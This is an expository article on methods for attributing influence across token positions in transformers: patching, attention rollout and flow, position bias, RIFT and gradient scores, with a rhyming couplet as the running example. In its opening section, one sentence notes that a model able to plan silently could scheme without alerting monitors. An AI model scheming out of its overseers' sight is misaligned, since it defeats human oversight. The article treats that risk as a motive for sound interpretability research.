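# Attributing influence across token positions in autoregressive transformers

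## How one token position can affect a later one

A large language model generates text one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word, or a mark such as a comma or a line break, and its position is its place in the sequence. Most current language models are autoregressive transformers, which are neural networks that use the tokens so far to assign a probability to every possible next token. After a token is drawn from those probabilities and added to the end of the text, the network runs again. Attribution across token positions is the study of how the network's computation at one position, the source, changes what it generates at a later position, the target.

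A researcher may be able to use a small classifier (a probe) to read information at a source position about a word that appears ten tokens later, even though no later position uses that information. The difference between information that can be read out and information that the model uses matters for oversight as well as for understanding. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) point out in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* that a model able to plan without putting the plan into words could scheme without alerting outside monitors.

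The usual example is a couplet from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025). Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight Anthropic model, received the heading "A rhyming couplet:" and the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". "Rabbit" rhymes with "grab it" and fits the mention of a carrot. The model may have chosen the word at the line break, before writing "His", or only after writing "starving", and the finished text is equally consistent with both. Telling which happened requires some knowledge of what information can pass between positions.

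### Columns, layers and attention

A transformer computes a separate column of internal states for each position. Each column starts with the token's embedding, a list of numbers that represents the token. This list passes through a stack of layers, each of which reads the current list and adds its own output to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream and treats it as a communication channel that does no processing itself. Whatever one layer adds stays there for later layers unless one of them removes it.

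Write $h_i^0$ for the embedding at position $i$ and $h_i^\ell$ for the residual stream there after layer $\ell$. In the form that *Thinking Outside the Box* (2026) uses, give or take notation, each layer does two things:

$$\tilde h_i^{\ell} = h_i^{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}^{\ell}\big(h_1^{\ell-1},\dots,h_i^{\ell-1}\big), \qquad h_i^{\ell} = \tilde h_i^{\ell} + \mathrm{MLP}^{\ell}\big(\tilde h_i^{\ell}\big).$$

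The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) processes each position separately, so only attention moves information between positions. After the last layer, $L$, the unembedding matrix turns $h_i^L$ into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns these scores into probabilities for the token at position $i+1$.

The causal mask restricts attention at position $i$ to positions 1 to $i$. *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024) states formally that the output at position $i$ depends only on tokens 1 to $i$. In the couplet, the states at the line break therefore exist before any word of the second line does, so any information about rabbits in them must come from the first line and the model's training.

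An attention layer consists of several heads working in parallel. With $x_i$ for the residual stream that a head takes in at position $i$, the head computes a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$, a key $k_i = W_K x_i$ and a value $v_i = W_V x_i$, and then (leaving out a scaling constant)

$$A_{ij} = \operatorname{softmax}_{j \le i}\,(q_i \cdot k_j), \qquad \text{output}_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, v_j .$$

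The head's queries and keys determine which positions it reads from. The weights $A_{ij}$, which add up to 1 for each $i$, are its attention pattern. The values determine what information it reads from those positions. For example, at the position of "starving", a head's query might match keys at the ends of lines, and the value it reads there might encode the sound of "grab it".

Elhage and colleagues stress that these two operations are separable, a distinction that matters for every method of attribution. A source position can affect a target by supplying a value or by changing the attention pattern. The attention weights have a fixed sum, so a stronger key at one position reduces the weight on all the others. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) builds graphs that hold the attention patterns fixed, and it states explicitly that the graphs account for the information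 that moved from one position to another but not for why the model moved it.

### Two routes and a limit on depth

Attention to earlier internal states is one of only two ways for a position to affect a later one during generation. The other is the emitted token, which becomes the next input. Tirosh, Amos and Geva (2026), in *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision*, write the two channels as

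$$h_j^{\ell} \to h_i^{\ell+1} \;\; (j \le i) \qquad \text{and} \qquad h_i^{L} \to p_i \to t_{i+1} \to h_{i+1}^{0},$$

where $p_i$ is the distribution over next tokens and $t_{i+1}$ the token drawn from it. The attention channel climbs one layer at every step. The token channel drops all the way from the top of one column to the bottom of the next.

If the tokens are held fixed, changing the state $h_j^k$ can affect later positions only in layers after $k$. Layers 1 to $k$ at those positions take their inputs from levels 0 to $k-1$, which the change leaves untouched, so their outputs stay the same. Layer $k+1$ is the first whose attention can use the altered state. The state's influence can therefore pass through at most $L-k$ attention steps on its way to any output, including steps through intermediate positions. When $k = L$, no layers remain, so the state can affect later positions only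 through the emitted token.

Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, has 26 layers and 2,304 numbers in each residual stream (Jacopin, 2026, *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*). If a representation of "rabbit" first formed at the line break in layer 20, later positions could act on it only in layers 21 to 26. The limit is stricter inside a prompt, where the next token is already given. The model's prediction goes unused at every prompt position except the final one, so the last layer's output at those positions affects nothing.

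*Full-bandwidth Transformer* (Wang, Cai et al., 2026) describes such past states as frozen in depth. During generation, a model keeps the keys and values of earlier positions in the KV cache to avoid recomputing them. Later positions can read them, but they can never return to the bottom of the stack for more processing, and the cache holds nothing computed from the top layer's output. The generated token does return to the bottom, but it carries very little information, at most $\log_2 100{,}000 \approx 17$ bits for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens.

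Because of this limit, a model sometimes works out the first step of a two-step question in a layer too late for it to complete the second. Tirosh and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Biran and colleagues in which feeding the state from the late layer back into an earlier one corrected up to 66% of such failures.

Both 2026 papers remove the limit by adding another channel. In the design by Tirosh and colleagues, the model feeds back a trimmed copy of its output distribution along with the token. Wang and colleagues feed back the top-layer state itself, and have trained models of up to about a billion parameters this way. In models with such a channel, a method that checks only the two routes of attention and tokens would miss part of the influence.

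### What "influence" can mean

Studies that report "the influence of position 12" may be answering quite different questions. Four are worth keeping apart, here put to the couplet.

- *Which input token mattered?* Replace "carrot" with another noun and see whether "rabbit" becomes less likely.
- *Which internal state mattered?* The line break is the same token in every poem, so the token by itself says nothing about rabbits. Its internal states can still differ from poem to poem, because attention has brought in the line before. Testing them means changing the state and leaving the text alone, for example by activation patching, which replaces a state in one run with the state from another.
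- *By which route?* Something at the line break might reach the column above "starving" through one attention head, by way of states at the words in between, or through the words themselves, if it made the model write "like a starving".
- *Is the measured effect direct or total?*

Even after identifying the right state, a researcher can easily mistake the route by which it has its effect. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) describes two possible arrangements of three components. In one, A affects C only through B. In the other, A affects C directly, and B reads from A and strengthens or weakens the signal. Ordinary patching gives the same result for both because a patch changes everything downstream. Path patching distinguishes them by letting the change reach only one chosen component.

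*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) treats the network as a causal graph and defines three effects of changing a state. The total effect is how much the output changes when the change can spread along every path. The direct effect is how much the output changes when the change can travel only along the direct path to the output. The indirect effect is what reaches the output by all the other paths. When McGrath and colleagues disabled an attention layer in a 7-billion-parameter model, a later layer often compensated for part of the loss, so a layer with a large direct effect could have a small total effect.

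The direct and indirect effects of A on B sum to the total effect only if the two contributions don't interact. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) describes the total as this sum, with a diagram in which A affects B both directly and through C. Suppose C copies A, and $B = A + C + AC$. Moving A from 0 to 1 raises B from 0 to 3. With C held at 0, the direct effect is 1. With A's direct input held at 0 and C moved to 1, the indirect effect is also 1. The remaining 1 comes from the product $AC$, which is nonzero only when both A and C are. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove the general result for transformers, that the total effect equals the pure direct effect plus the pure indirect effect plus an interaction term. The conditions for an interaction are always present, since the residual stream carries information around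 any component a researcher might patch.

Across positions, whether an effect counts as "direct" also depends on what the researcher holds fixed. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes that multiplying a state by the unembedding matrix (the "logit lens") measures the state's direct effect on the output at its own position. This method misses any effect that passes through later layers. Unless it travels through the emitted token, an effect on a later position needs at least one attention step, so it must pass through later layers. Finding "rabbit" with the logit lens at the line break therefore shows that the state pushes the model towards "rabbit" as the next word, although the model writes a different word there. Ameisen and colleagues use "direct" more broadly, so an edge in their graphs may pass through attention heads as long as the attention patterns stay frozen.

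### Planning and improvising

Hanna and Ameisen define two kinds of planning in causal terms. For a prompt of $n$ tokens and a later word or concept $t$, *forward planning* occurs if the model has an internal representation of $t$ that causes it to output $t$ at position $n+k$, with $k > 1$. *Backward planning* occurs if the same representation also causes the model to write a context that leads up to $t$.

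A model's representation of a later token can affect that token without affecting the ones in between. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may well represent Austin by the time it has processed "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" two tokens later, but it would still write "is". By contrast, when a model completes "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an accountant", the choice of "an" over "a" depends on the upcoming "accountant".

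Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, make the same distinction but define forward planning more loosely, as the creation of early representations that encode properties of a later word. They require a causal effect only for planning they call "successful". The causal definition seems better to keep because, as Hanna and Ameisen observe, a probe could predict many future tokens of a model that prints 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, even though that task needs no plan. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, name the two grades of evidence separately. A layer and position holds a "planning-compatible" representation if a probe can decode the coming rhyme from it unusually well. It is a causally active planning site only if swapping in the state from a run with a different rhyme changes the output to that rhyme.

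In rough outline, a model that plans the couplet would use attention at the line break to bring in the sound of "grab it" and the mention of a carrot, and the layers at that position would form a representation of "rabbit". Later positions would attend to this representation. It would raise the probability of "like a", which starts a comparison that can end in "rabbit", and at "starving" it would raise the probability of "rabbit" itself. A model that improvises would write "His hunger was like a starving" because each word suits the words before it. It would bring in the sound and the carrot from the first line and combine them into "rabbit" only at "starving".

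The first line matters causally in both accounts, so showing that a change to "grab it" changes the rhyme settles nothing. What separates them is whether a representation of the coming word, at a position before the second line, affects that line. Lindsey and colleagues report that it does in Claude 3.5 Haiku, whereas Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, found improvisation when they gave the couplet to Gemma 2 2B. (Why early positions would hold such information at all is a separate dispute, between pre-caching, where the model computes it for the benefit of later tokens, and breadcrumbs, where work done for the next token happens to help later ones too.)

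To distinguish the two routes, Lindsey and colleagues ran two versions of a test, both of which changed the model's internal state at the line break. In the first, they forced the model to keep "His hunger was like a starving" and measured the probability of "rabbit". Because the words were the same, any change in that probability must have come through attention to internal states. In the second, they let the model rewrite the line. New words that lead up to a new ending would be evidence of backward planning.

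### When the measured word comes next

The couplet's prompt ends at the line break, when "rabbit" is still seven words away. Many experiments instead use a prompt that includes most of the second line, so the rhyme word is the next token. An intervention at the last prompt token then cannot distinguish planning from improvising. The next-token probabilities are computed directly from the residual stream at that position. Whether the model chose the word much earlier or is choosing it now, it must represent the word there, at least in the upper layers. Pushing that state towards another word will tend to make the model write that other word in either case. With $k = 1$, there are also no words in between for a plan to shape.

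In one of Jacopin's experiments on Gemma 2 2B, the prompt stopped after "And found a hidden passage", where the next word should rhyme with "about". Jacopin suppressed features (directions in the model's internal states that represent a recognisable property) for the "-out" rhymes and injected one for "around" at each of 31 positions in turn. The probability of "around" stayed near 5 in 100 million at every position except the last, where it rose to 0.457. In the first version of the paper, Jacopin called that position the planning site, by analogy with the line break in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In a note added in July 2026, Jacopin concedes that it was the final prompt token, renames it the "commitment site", and reports that the same intervention at the line break has no effect in these models.

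A lone spike at the last position is, if anything, what we would expect from improvisation. Nainani and colleagues define an improvising feature as one that points to a later word but has a causal effect only at the position just before that word. They count a feature as planning only if suppressing it earlier removes the later word and also changes the next token and at least one of the tokens in between.

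## Estimating influence from attention weights

Attention weights are the easiest evidence to obtain about which earlier positions affected a later one, because the model already computes them for every head when it processes a text. However, if a head at "starving" puts a weight of 0.6 on the line break, that doesn't establish that the rhyme came from there. $A_{ij}$ is only the weight on position $j$'s value vector in one head's output at position $i$. It doesn't account for the size and content of that vector, what later layers do with the output, or how much of the state at the line break came from other positions in earlier layers.

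Researchers disputed this inference before today's language models existed. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace compared attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance, the gradient of the prediction and the change in the prediction when they removed the word. According to *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020), a summary of the debate, attention was often uncorrelated with the gradient measures, and Jain and Wallace could often find completely different weights that gave the same prediction. In *Is Attention Interpretable?* (2019), Serrano and Smith altered the weights directly and concluded that attention is only a noisy predictor of importance. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year that such results don't rule out attention as an explanation, and proposed four tests for deciding when it is one.

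Most of those experiments used small text classifiers with a single attention layer, so their results apply only loosely to a model with hundreds of heads. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) applies a more demanding test to GPT-2, OPT and Llama models. The test first confirms that an intervention moved 16 to 24% of the attention, then checks whether the model's behaviour changed in the predicted direction. Without the first check, unchanged behaviour might only mean that the intervention failed to move the attention.

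### Large weights on small vectors

A head's output is a weighted sum, so a large weight on a tiny vector adds little to it. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, fold the value and output matrices into one function (leaving out a bias term here),

$$\text{output}_i = \sum_{j} A_{ij}\, f(x_j), \qquad f(x) = W_O W_V\, x,$$

and measure the contribution of position $j$ by the length $\lVert A_{ij} f(x_j)\rVert$ instead of by $A_{ij}$ alone. They applied this value-norm weighting to BERT, an encoder, which is a transformer with no causal mask, so that every position can read every other. BERT's heads attend heavily to the separator token that marks the end of a passage. In 992 Wikipedia extracts, Kobayashi and colleagues found that the separator's transformed vectors were small where its weights were large (a rank correlation of −0.69), so it contributed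 little after all. For ordinary words the correlation was only −0.06.

In autoregressive models the mismatch is easiest to see at the first token. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025), Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 405B directs almost 80% of its attention in a typical prompt to the beginning-of-sequence token. A token that attracts a large share of the weight despite having little meaning is called an attention sink. In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024), Gu and colleagues found that the sink's key and value vectors are both short, and traced the high weight to the small angle between the key and the queries. In *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026), Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues measured value vectors in five models from the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families, and found that the sink's was typically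 between 0.05 and 0.30 times as long as the median in the same head. At a ratio of 0.1, a weight of 0.8 on the sink contributes less than a weight of 0.1 on a token whose value vector has the median length.

Barbero and colleagues explain sinks as a way for a head to do almost nothing. A head's attention weights must add up to 1, so it can't switch off, but it can put its weight on a value vector close to zero. One first-layer head in Gemma 7B attends sharply to the previous token when that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the first token, which has the smallest value vector. How much attention the first token gets depends on the architecture. In a baseline model from *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an average of 46.7% of the attention went to the first token. Adding a learned gate that can scale down a head's output reduced the share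 to 4.8%.

Value norms alone don't capture a sink's full influence. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) uses them to distinguish computationally active sinks from idle ones, but *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) argues that a sink with a small norm can still matter. The sink adds the same small bias to most positions because they attend strongly to it. Mudarisov and colleagues found that this bias has a consistent direction, slightly opposed to the other tokens' value vectors. A sink also affects the output by taking weight away from other tokens, which no measure of its own value vector would reveal. In Barbero and colleagues' test on Gemma 7B, changing "greatest" to "best" altered the states at other positions far more when the first token, which acts as the sink, was removed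 from the input than when it was kept.

Deleting the first column of the attention map does not always remove every attention sink. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) reports further sinks that form in the middle layers of some models, for example at tokens 1,120 and 2,768 of one text in a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model.

### Combining layers: rollout and flow

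Even a perfect account of one layer would leave out the routes through several. By the middle of the network, the state at a position is a mixture of material from many tokens, so attention to that position isn't attention to its token. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed two ways to trace the weights back to the input. Both start by averaging each layer's attention over its heads, giving $\bar A^\ell$, and mixing in the identity matrix to represent the residual stream:

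$$W^\ell = \tfrac12\,\bar A^\ell + \tfrac12\, I .$$

Half of what is at a position after layer $\ell$ thus counts as having been there before, and attention brings in the other half. *Attention rollout* multiplies these matrices:

$$\text{rollout}(s \to t) = \big(W^L W^{L-1} \cdots W^1\big)_{ts} = \sum_{s=j_0,\,j_1,\dots,\,j_L=t}\ \prod_{\ell=1}^{L} W^\ell_{j_\ell\, j_{\ell-1}} .$$

The sum runs over every route from source $s$ at the bottom of the network to target $t$ at the top, with one step per layer. The product gives the share that reaches $t$ along each route.

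*Attention flow* treats the same weights as the capacities of pipes. It is the largest total flow from $s$ at the bottom to $t$ at the top such that no pipe carries more than its capacity and, at every junction in between, as much flows out as flows in:

$$\text{flow}(s \to t) = \max_{f}\ \sum_{j} f^1_{js} \quad \text{subject to} \quad 0 \le f^\ell_{ij} \le W^\ell_{ij}, \quad \sum_j f^\ell_{ij} = \sum_k f^{\ell+1}_{ki}\ \ (1 \le \ell < L).$$

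Here $f^\ell_{ij}$ is the flow from position $j$ to position $i$ in layer $\ell$. It enters only at $s$ and leaves only at $t$.

Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout and flow on a six-layer encoder that predicts whether the next verb should be singular or plural. They compared the results with the change in the prediction when each input token in turn was replaced with an "unknown" token. At the last layer, the rank correlation with this change was 0.29 for raw attention, 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. On a pretrained sentiment classifier, where they compared with gradients instead, no correlation exceeded 0.14. They warned that with a causal mask both methods would favour the first tokens, so applying them to a decoder, which generates text, would first require correcting for the number of positions each position can attend to. Many users of the two methods have skipped this correction.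 Metzger and colleagues later extended attention flow to decoders in *Attention Flows for General Transformers* (2022), using a normalisation to remove the dependence on position.

### Why sums over routes favour early tokens

The bias is already visible with two layers and three tokens. Suppose each position attends equally to itself and everything before it, so that the attention rows are $(1,0,0)$, $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12,0)$ and $(\tfrac13,\tfrac13,\tfrac13)$. Mixing in the identity gives, for both layers,

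$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0\\[2pt] \tfrac14 & \tfrac34 & 0\\[2pt] \tfrac16 & \tfrac16 & \tfrac23 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The target is position 3. From token 1 there are three routes:

- stay at 1, then move to 3: $1 \times \tfrac16 = \tfrac{12}{72}$
- move to 2, then to 3: $\tfrac14 \times \tfrac16 = \tfrac{3}{72}$
- move to 3, then stay: $\tfrac16 \times \tfrac23 = \tfrac{8}{72}$

The routes from token 1 add up to $\tfrac{23}{72}$, or 0.32. Token 2 has two routes, worth $\tfrac34 \times \tfrac16 + \tfrac16 \times \tfrac23 = \tfrac{17}{72}$, or 0.24. Token 3 has one, worth $\tfrac23 \times \tfrac23 = \tfrac{32}{72}$, or 0.44. Position 3 gives tokens 1 and 2 equal attention in both layers, yet token 1's rollout score is about a third higher, only because it comes earlier in the sequence.

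In general, a route from $s$ to $t$ has to cover $t-s$ positions in $L$ layers and can never go back, so the number of routes is the number of ways to divide $t-s$ steps among $L$ layers:

$$N(s,t) = \binom{t-s+L-1}{L-1}.$$

With $L=2$, this gives the three, two and one routes of the example. In a 28-layer model, the token just before the target has 28 routes to it, whereas a token 100 positions before the target has roughly $3 \times 10^{27}$. In *RIFT*, Jin, Dong and Li (2026) consider the case where every edge has the same weight $c$. Rollout then equals $c^L N(s,t)$, which grows roughly as the distance to the power $L-1$, and attention flow equals $c\,(t-s+1)$, which grows linearly with distance.

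Real edges differ in weight, but attention flow is in trouble anyway. Everything that reaches the target must pass through its last layer of incoming edges, and a flow from $s$ can only use those that start at $s$ or later. Hence

$$\text{flow}(s \to t) \le \sum_{j=s}^{t} W^L_{tj} .$$

Moving the source closer to the target only removes terms from this sum. In the three-token example, the bounds are 1, 5/6 and 2/3. With two layers, the flows are 1/2, 1/3 and 2/3, so only the last reaches its bound. With five such layers, all three flows equal their bounds, and attention flow ranks the tokens in order of appearance. In one of the models that Jin and colleagues tested, the flow equalled its bound. When this happens, the score depends only on the last layer, and its ranking of the tokens carries no information about their content.

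### Position bias in real models

Rollout is less extreme because each row of $W^\ell$ sums to 1, so the routes divide a fixed total, however many there are. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu et al., 2025) analyses the attention-only case, with no residual stream. When influence is traced back from the target, each layer can move it to earlier positions but never to later ones, and position 1 can attend only to itself, so with enough layers all the influence ends up at position 1. Trained models instead tend to depend most on the beginning and end of the input and least on the middle. Two papers from early 2026 explain the difference by adding the residual stream back into the analysis.

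Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, derives the profile for a network with random weights, where queries and keys are unrelated and attention is therefore spread evenly, as in the three-token example. Let $x = s/t$ be the source's place in the prompt, and let attention have weight $\alpha$ and the residual stream $1-\alpha$. For long prompts the influence of the input at $x$ on the final state is

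$$\rho(x) = (1-\alpha)^L\,\delta(1-x) + \sum_{r=1}^{L} \binom{L}{r}\alpha^r (1-\alpha)^{L-r}\, \frac{(\ln 1/x)^{r-1}}{(r-1)!},$$

where $r$ counts the layers in which a route passes through attention. The first term is a spike at the final token, whose own residual stream leads straight to the output. The terms in the sum with $r \ge 2$ grow without limit towards the start of the prompt. In between lies a trough. An untrained 24-layer Qwen2-0.5B matched the predicted shape with a rank correlation of 0.99, and it made no difference whether Chowdhury included the model's positional encoding.

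Chowdhury calls the middle positions a factorial dead zone, with influence of order $1/(L-1)!$, or about $4 \times 10^{-23}$ for 24 layers. But the measured influence in the trough was only about 100 times lower than at the peaks before training and 1,000 times lower after it. The factorial applies to routes that pass through attention in every layer. As Chowdhury acknowledges, routes that mostly use the residual stream raise the minimum considerably. When trained on real text, the model also developed sharp spikes at document boundaries, so attention had learned to respond to content on top of the general profile.

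Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, repair rollout itself. They replace the fixed half with a weight $\lambda_\ell$ for each layer, computed from how much the attention output contributes to the length of the residual stream:

$$R^\ell = (1-\lambda_\ell)\, I + \lambda_\ell\, A^\ell .$$

They prove that the causal mask shifts influence towards early tokens, while a stronger residual stream and encodings that favour nearby tokens shift it towards recent ones. As depth goes to infinity, rollout collapses onto the first token if the $\lambda_\ell$ add up to infinity, so any fixed weight, including one half, eventually gives the same collapse as no residual stream. For comparison, they measured how strongly the predicted token's probability responds to small changes in each input embedding, averaged over many texts. They defined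 the gap between the rollout profile and the measured one as the average distance that influence would have to move, as a fraction of the sequence. Across ten models of 3 to 176 billion parameters and three collections of text, the average gap was 0.62 with attention only, 0.60 with a fixed weight of one half and 0.09 with the measured weights.

Abnar and Zuidema's value of one half evidently gives attention too much weight. A bigger problem for attribution is that Herasimchyk and colleagues matched the average influence profiles of half their models after removing the content-dependent part of attention. A score can therefore reproduce a model's average profile without any information about the words in the text. People who use attribution usually want to know which token mattered in a particular prompt, and matching the average profile is no evidence that a score can identify that token.

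### Following only the strongest route

Jin and colleagues test that directly. Their method, published in October 2026, keeps rollout's weights $W^\ell$ but drops the sum. It treats each edge as a wire with resistance $1/W^\ell_{ij}$ and scores a source by the single route with the least total resistance:

$$\text{RIFT}(s) = \left(\ \min_{s=j_0 \le j_1 \le \dots \le j_L=t}\ \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \frac{1}{W^\ell_{j_\ell\, j_{\ell-1}}}\right)^{-1}.$$

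A shortest-path algorithm finds the best route for every source in one sweep from the last layer to the first. An edge of weight 0.01 adds 100 to a route's resistance, so one such edge is enough to rule the route out. In the three-token example, the best routes from tokens 1 and 2 have resistances of 7 and 7.33, so their scores differ by 5%, while rollout's scores differ by 35%.

Jin and colleagues ran the test on three Qwen3 models and one Llama 3.2 model, using 576 prompts they had not seen while developing the method. Most prompts required the model to look something up in a list of records such as "river: M" and answer with one letter. The remaining 128 were questions about Wikipedia paragraphs with one-word answers. In each prompt, Jin and colleagues chose 12 source tokens, replaced each with another token of the same kind, and recorded how much the answer's score changed relative to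 a wrong letter's score or, for the Wikipedia questions, how much the answer's log-probability changed. They did this twice per token with different replacements and averaged the sizes of the two effects. A method's result is the rank correlation between its 12 scores and these 12 effects, averaged over prompts.

| Task | Prompts | Agreement between two replacements | RIFT | Token distance | Rollout | Attention flow |
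|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up one record | 283 | 0.62 | 0.55 | −0.11 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| Look up via a second record | 34 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.50 | −0.03 | −0.50 |
| Recall the first of two values | 131 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.04 | 0.21 | −0.04 |
| Wikipedia questions | 128 | 0.65 | 0.68 | −0.15 | 0.32 | 0.14 |

Over the nine combinations of model and prompt type, RIFT's correlation ranged from 0.52 to 0.68, and none of the three baselines exceeded 0.37. Token distance, which favours tokens near the answer, did well on the two-record task because many of those prompts placed the records just before the question. In 383 of the 384 Qwen3 prompts, attention flow ranked the 12 tokens exactly from earliest to latest, but the measured effects were almost unrelated to position. The relevant record could be anywhere in most prompts, so rollout's preference for early tokens could not be right by accident.

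The third column shows a limit on what any score could achieve. Two random replacements of the same token have different effects, and across the nine datasets their agreement was only 0.59 to 0.71. Against a single replacement, RIFT reached 77 to 96% of that agreement. A perfect score could exceed 100% of it, because the second replacement is itself a noisy predictor. Jin and colleagues estimate that a perfect score would correlate with the averaged effects at about 0.86 to 0.91, so RIFT has a fair amount of room to improve.

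Much of RIFT's success comes from finding the relevant record. In the synthetic prompts, a score that only marks that record's tokens would reach a correlation of 0.65 to 0.70, higher than RIFT's, but it requires knowing in advance which record is relevant. Among the other tokens, RIFT's correlation was only 0.19 to 0.33, although the effects there are small, and even the effects measured with two different replacements correlated at no more than 0.43. On the Wikipedia questions, RIFT reached 0.68 and 0.67, compared with 0.61 and 0.60 for the corresponding marking score.

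Simpler scores came closer to RIFT than the standard baselines did. The strongest single attention weight from the answer position to a token trailed RIFT by 0.03 to 0.20, and the route with the widest bottleneck tied with it in four of the nine datasets. Weighting the edges by value norms made no consistent difference on the synthetic prompts and made the results slightly worse on the Wikipedia ones. Gradient × input, which multiplies each token's embedding by the gradient of the answer with respect to it, reached only 0.18 to 0.33 on the synthetic prompts.

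Other evidence on rollout is mixed. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) tested how well ten methods place weight on the passage containing the answer instead of an irrelevant story, and rollout came last. The story always came first, so the layout penalises any preference for early tokens. (The best methods scored between 2 and 5 on a scale whose stated normalisation should cap it at 1, so only the ranking is usable.) However, Jin and colleagues cite an agreement of about 0.5 between rollout and patching from the same paper. How much the position bias hurts depends on where the important tokens are.

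Jin and colleagues tested RIFT only on prompts of at most 307 tokens, models of at most 4 billion parameters and single-token answers. They didn't compare it with versions of rollout and flow that correct for position. They also have no proof that influence should follow one route. If attention were fixed and the rest of the network linear, the sum over all routes would be the correct answer. They hypothesise that content mostly travels through a few heads that specialise in copying and retrieval, and the routes they found are consistent with this. From the token holding the answer, the best route was a single jump to the answer position in 94 to 100% of prompts. On the synthetic tasks, that jump was mostly at layer 20 of 28 in the two smaller Qwen3 models.

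Computing a score like this takes about a millisecond per prompt, while replacing every token takes several seconds, so the score is a quick way to decide where to look. (Other researchers have fitted weights for individual heads to the results of ablations, or looked for "receiver heads", whose attention converges on a few earlier sentences; later sections return to both.) But nobody has intervened at layer 20 to check that the answer passes through it. The couplet raises another problem, because Jin and colleagues tested RIFT by replacing input tokens, and the question there is about the internal state at the line break, a token that is the same in every poem. A strong route from the line break to "starving" would have the same score whether the value vector encoded "rabbit", the sound of "grab it" or only the fact that a line had ended, and whether or not later layers used it.

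## Estimating influence from gradients

A gradient, unlike an attention weight, depends on the content of the value vectors and on everything later layers do with that content. Let $F$ be the log-probability of "rabbit" at the position of "starving", and let $h_s^\ell$ be the residual stream at the line break after layer $\ell$. The gradient $\partial F/\partial h_s^\ell$ is a list of numbers as long as the state itself. Each one is the rate at which $F$ would change if the matching number in the state moved slightly and the rest of the network recomputed. For a small change $\delta$ to the state,

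$$F(h_s^\ell+\delta) \approx F(h_s^\ell) + \delta\cdot \frac{\partial F}{\partial h_s^\ell}.$$

### One backward pass for every position

Testing every site by intervention means running the model again for each one. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion sites for a prompt of 1,024 tokens in Chinchilla 70B, a Google DeepMind model, if each neuron at each position is a site of its own. The gradients for all of them take a single backward pass, because the chain rule gives the gradients at one layer from those at the layer above. With $g_i^\ell$ for the gradient at position $i$ after layer $\ell$,

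$$g_j^{\ell-1} = \sum_{i \ge j} \left(\frac{\partial h_i^{\ell}}{\partial h_j^{\ell-1}}\right)^{\!\top} g_i^{\ell}.$$

After the last layer, only the target position has a nonzero gradient. One layer down, so do the positions that the target attends to, and the sweep continues in this way to the embeddings. (During training, the same calculation gives early positions credit for later tokens, which matters for why they hold information about those tokens at all.)

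The backward pass requires extra memory because the model has to keep its internal states until the pass reaches them. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) defines a token's influence as the effect of removing it, and describes the gradient as an approximation to this effect that needs significant extra computation and memory.

The derivative of an attention layer covers both the value that a source position supplies and that position's effect on the attention pattern. It doesn't cover the choice of emitted token, because drawing a token is a discrete step with no derivative. The gradient of "rabbit" is therefore computed with the words "His hunger was like a starving" held fixed.

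### Turning a gradient into a score

To estimate influence, a researcher multiplies the gradient by a particular change in the state. The gradient alone can be large even when the state contains nothing relevant. For example, a model might respond strongly if a "rabbit" signal were added at the line break in a poem, even though no such signal is present there.

In activation patching, that change is the difference between the state in the clean run, $h_s$, and the state in the corrupted run, $h'_s$. Setting $\delta = h'_s - h_s$ in the approximation above gives

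$$F(h'_s)-F(h_s) \;\approx\; (h'_s-h_s)\cdot \left.\frac{\partial F}{\partial h_s}\right|_{\text{clean run}} .$$

The right-hand side is attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed in 2022. Two forward passes provide the states and one backward pass provides the gradients for estimates at every layer and position. Estimating the effect of the opposite intervention, which puts clean states into the corrupted run, requires the gradient from the corrupted run. The two estimates can differ because the gradient can differ between the two runs.

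Gradient × input is the special case in which the replacement is zero. For a token with embedding $x_s$,

$$x_s\cdot\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_s} \;\approx\; F(x) - F(x \text{ with } x_s = 0).$$

*Matryoshka attribution* (2026) points out that interpretability researchers rediscovered this older method and renamed it attribution patching. The choice of replacement still matters. No token has a zero embedding, so gradient × input estimates the effect of a change that no text could produce. This may partly explain why it did poorly when Jin and colleagues compared it with the effects of real token replacements.

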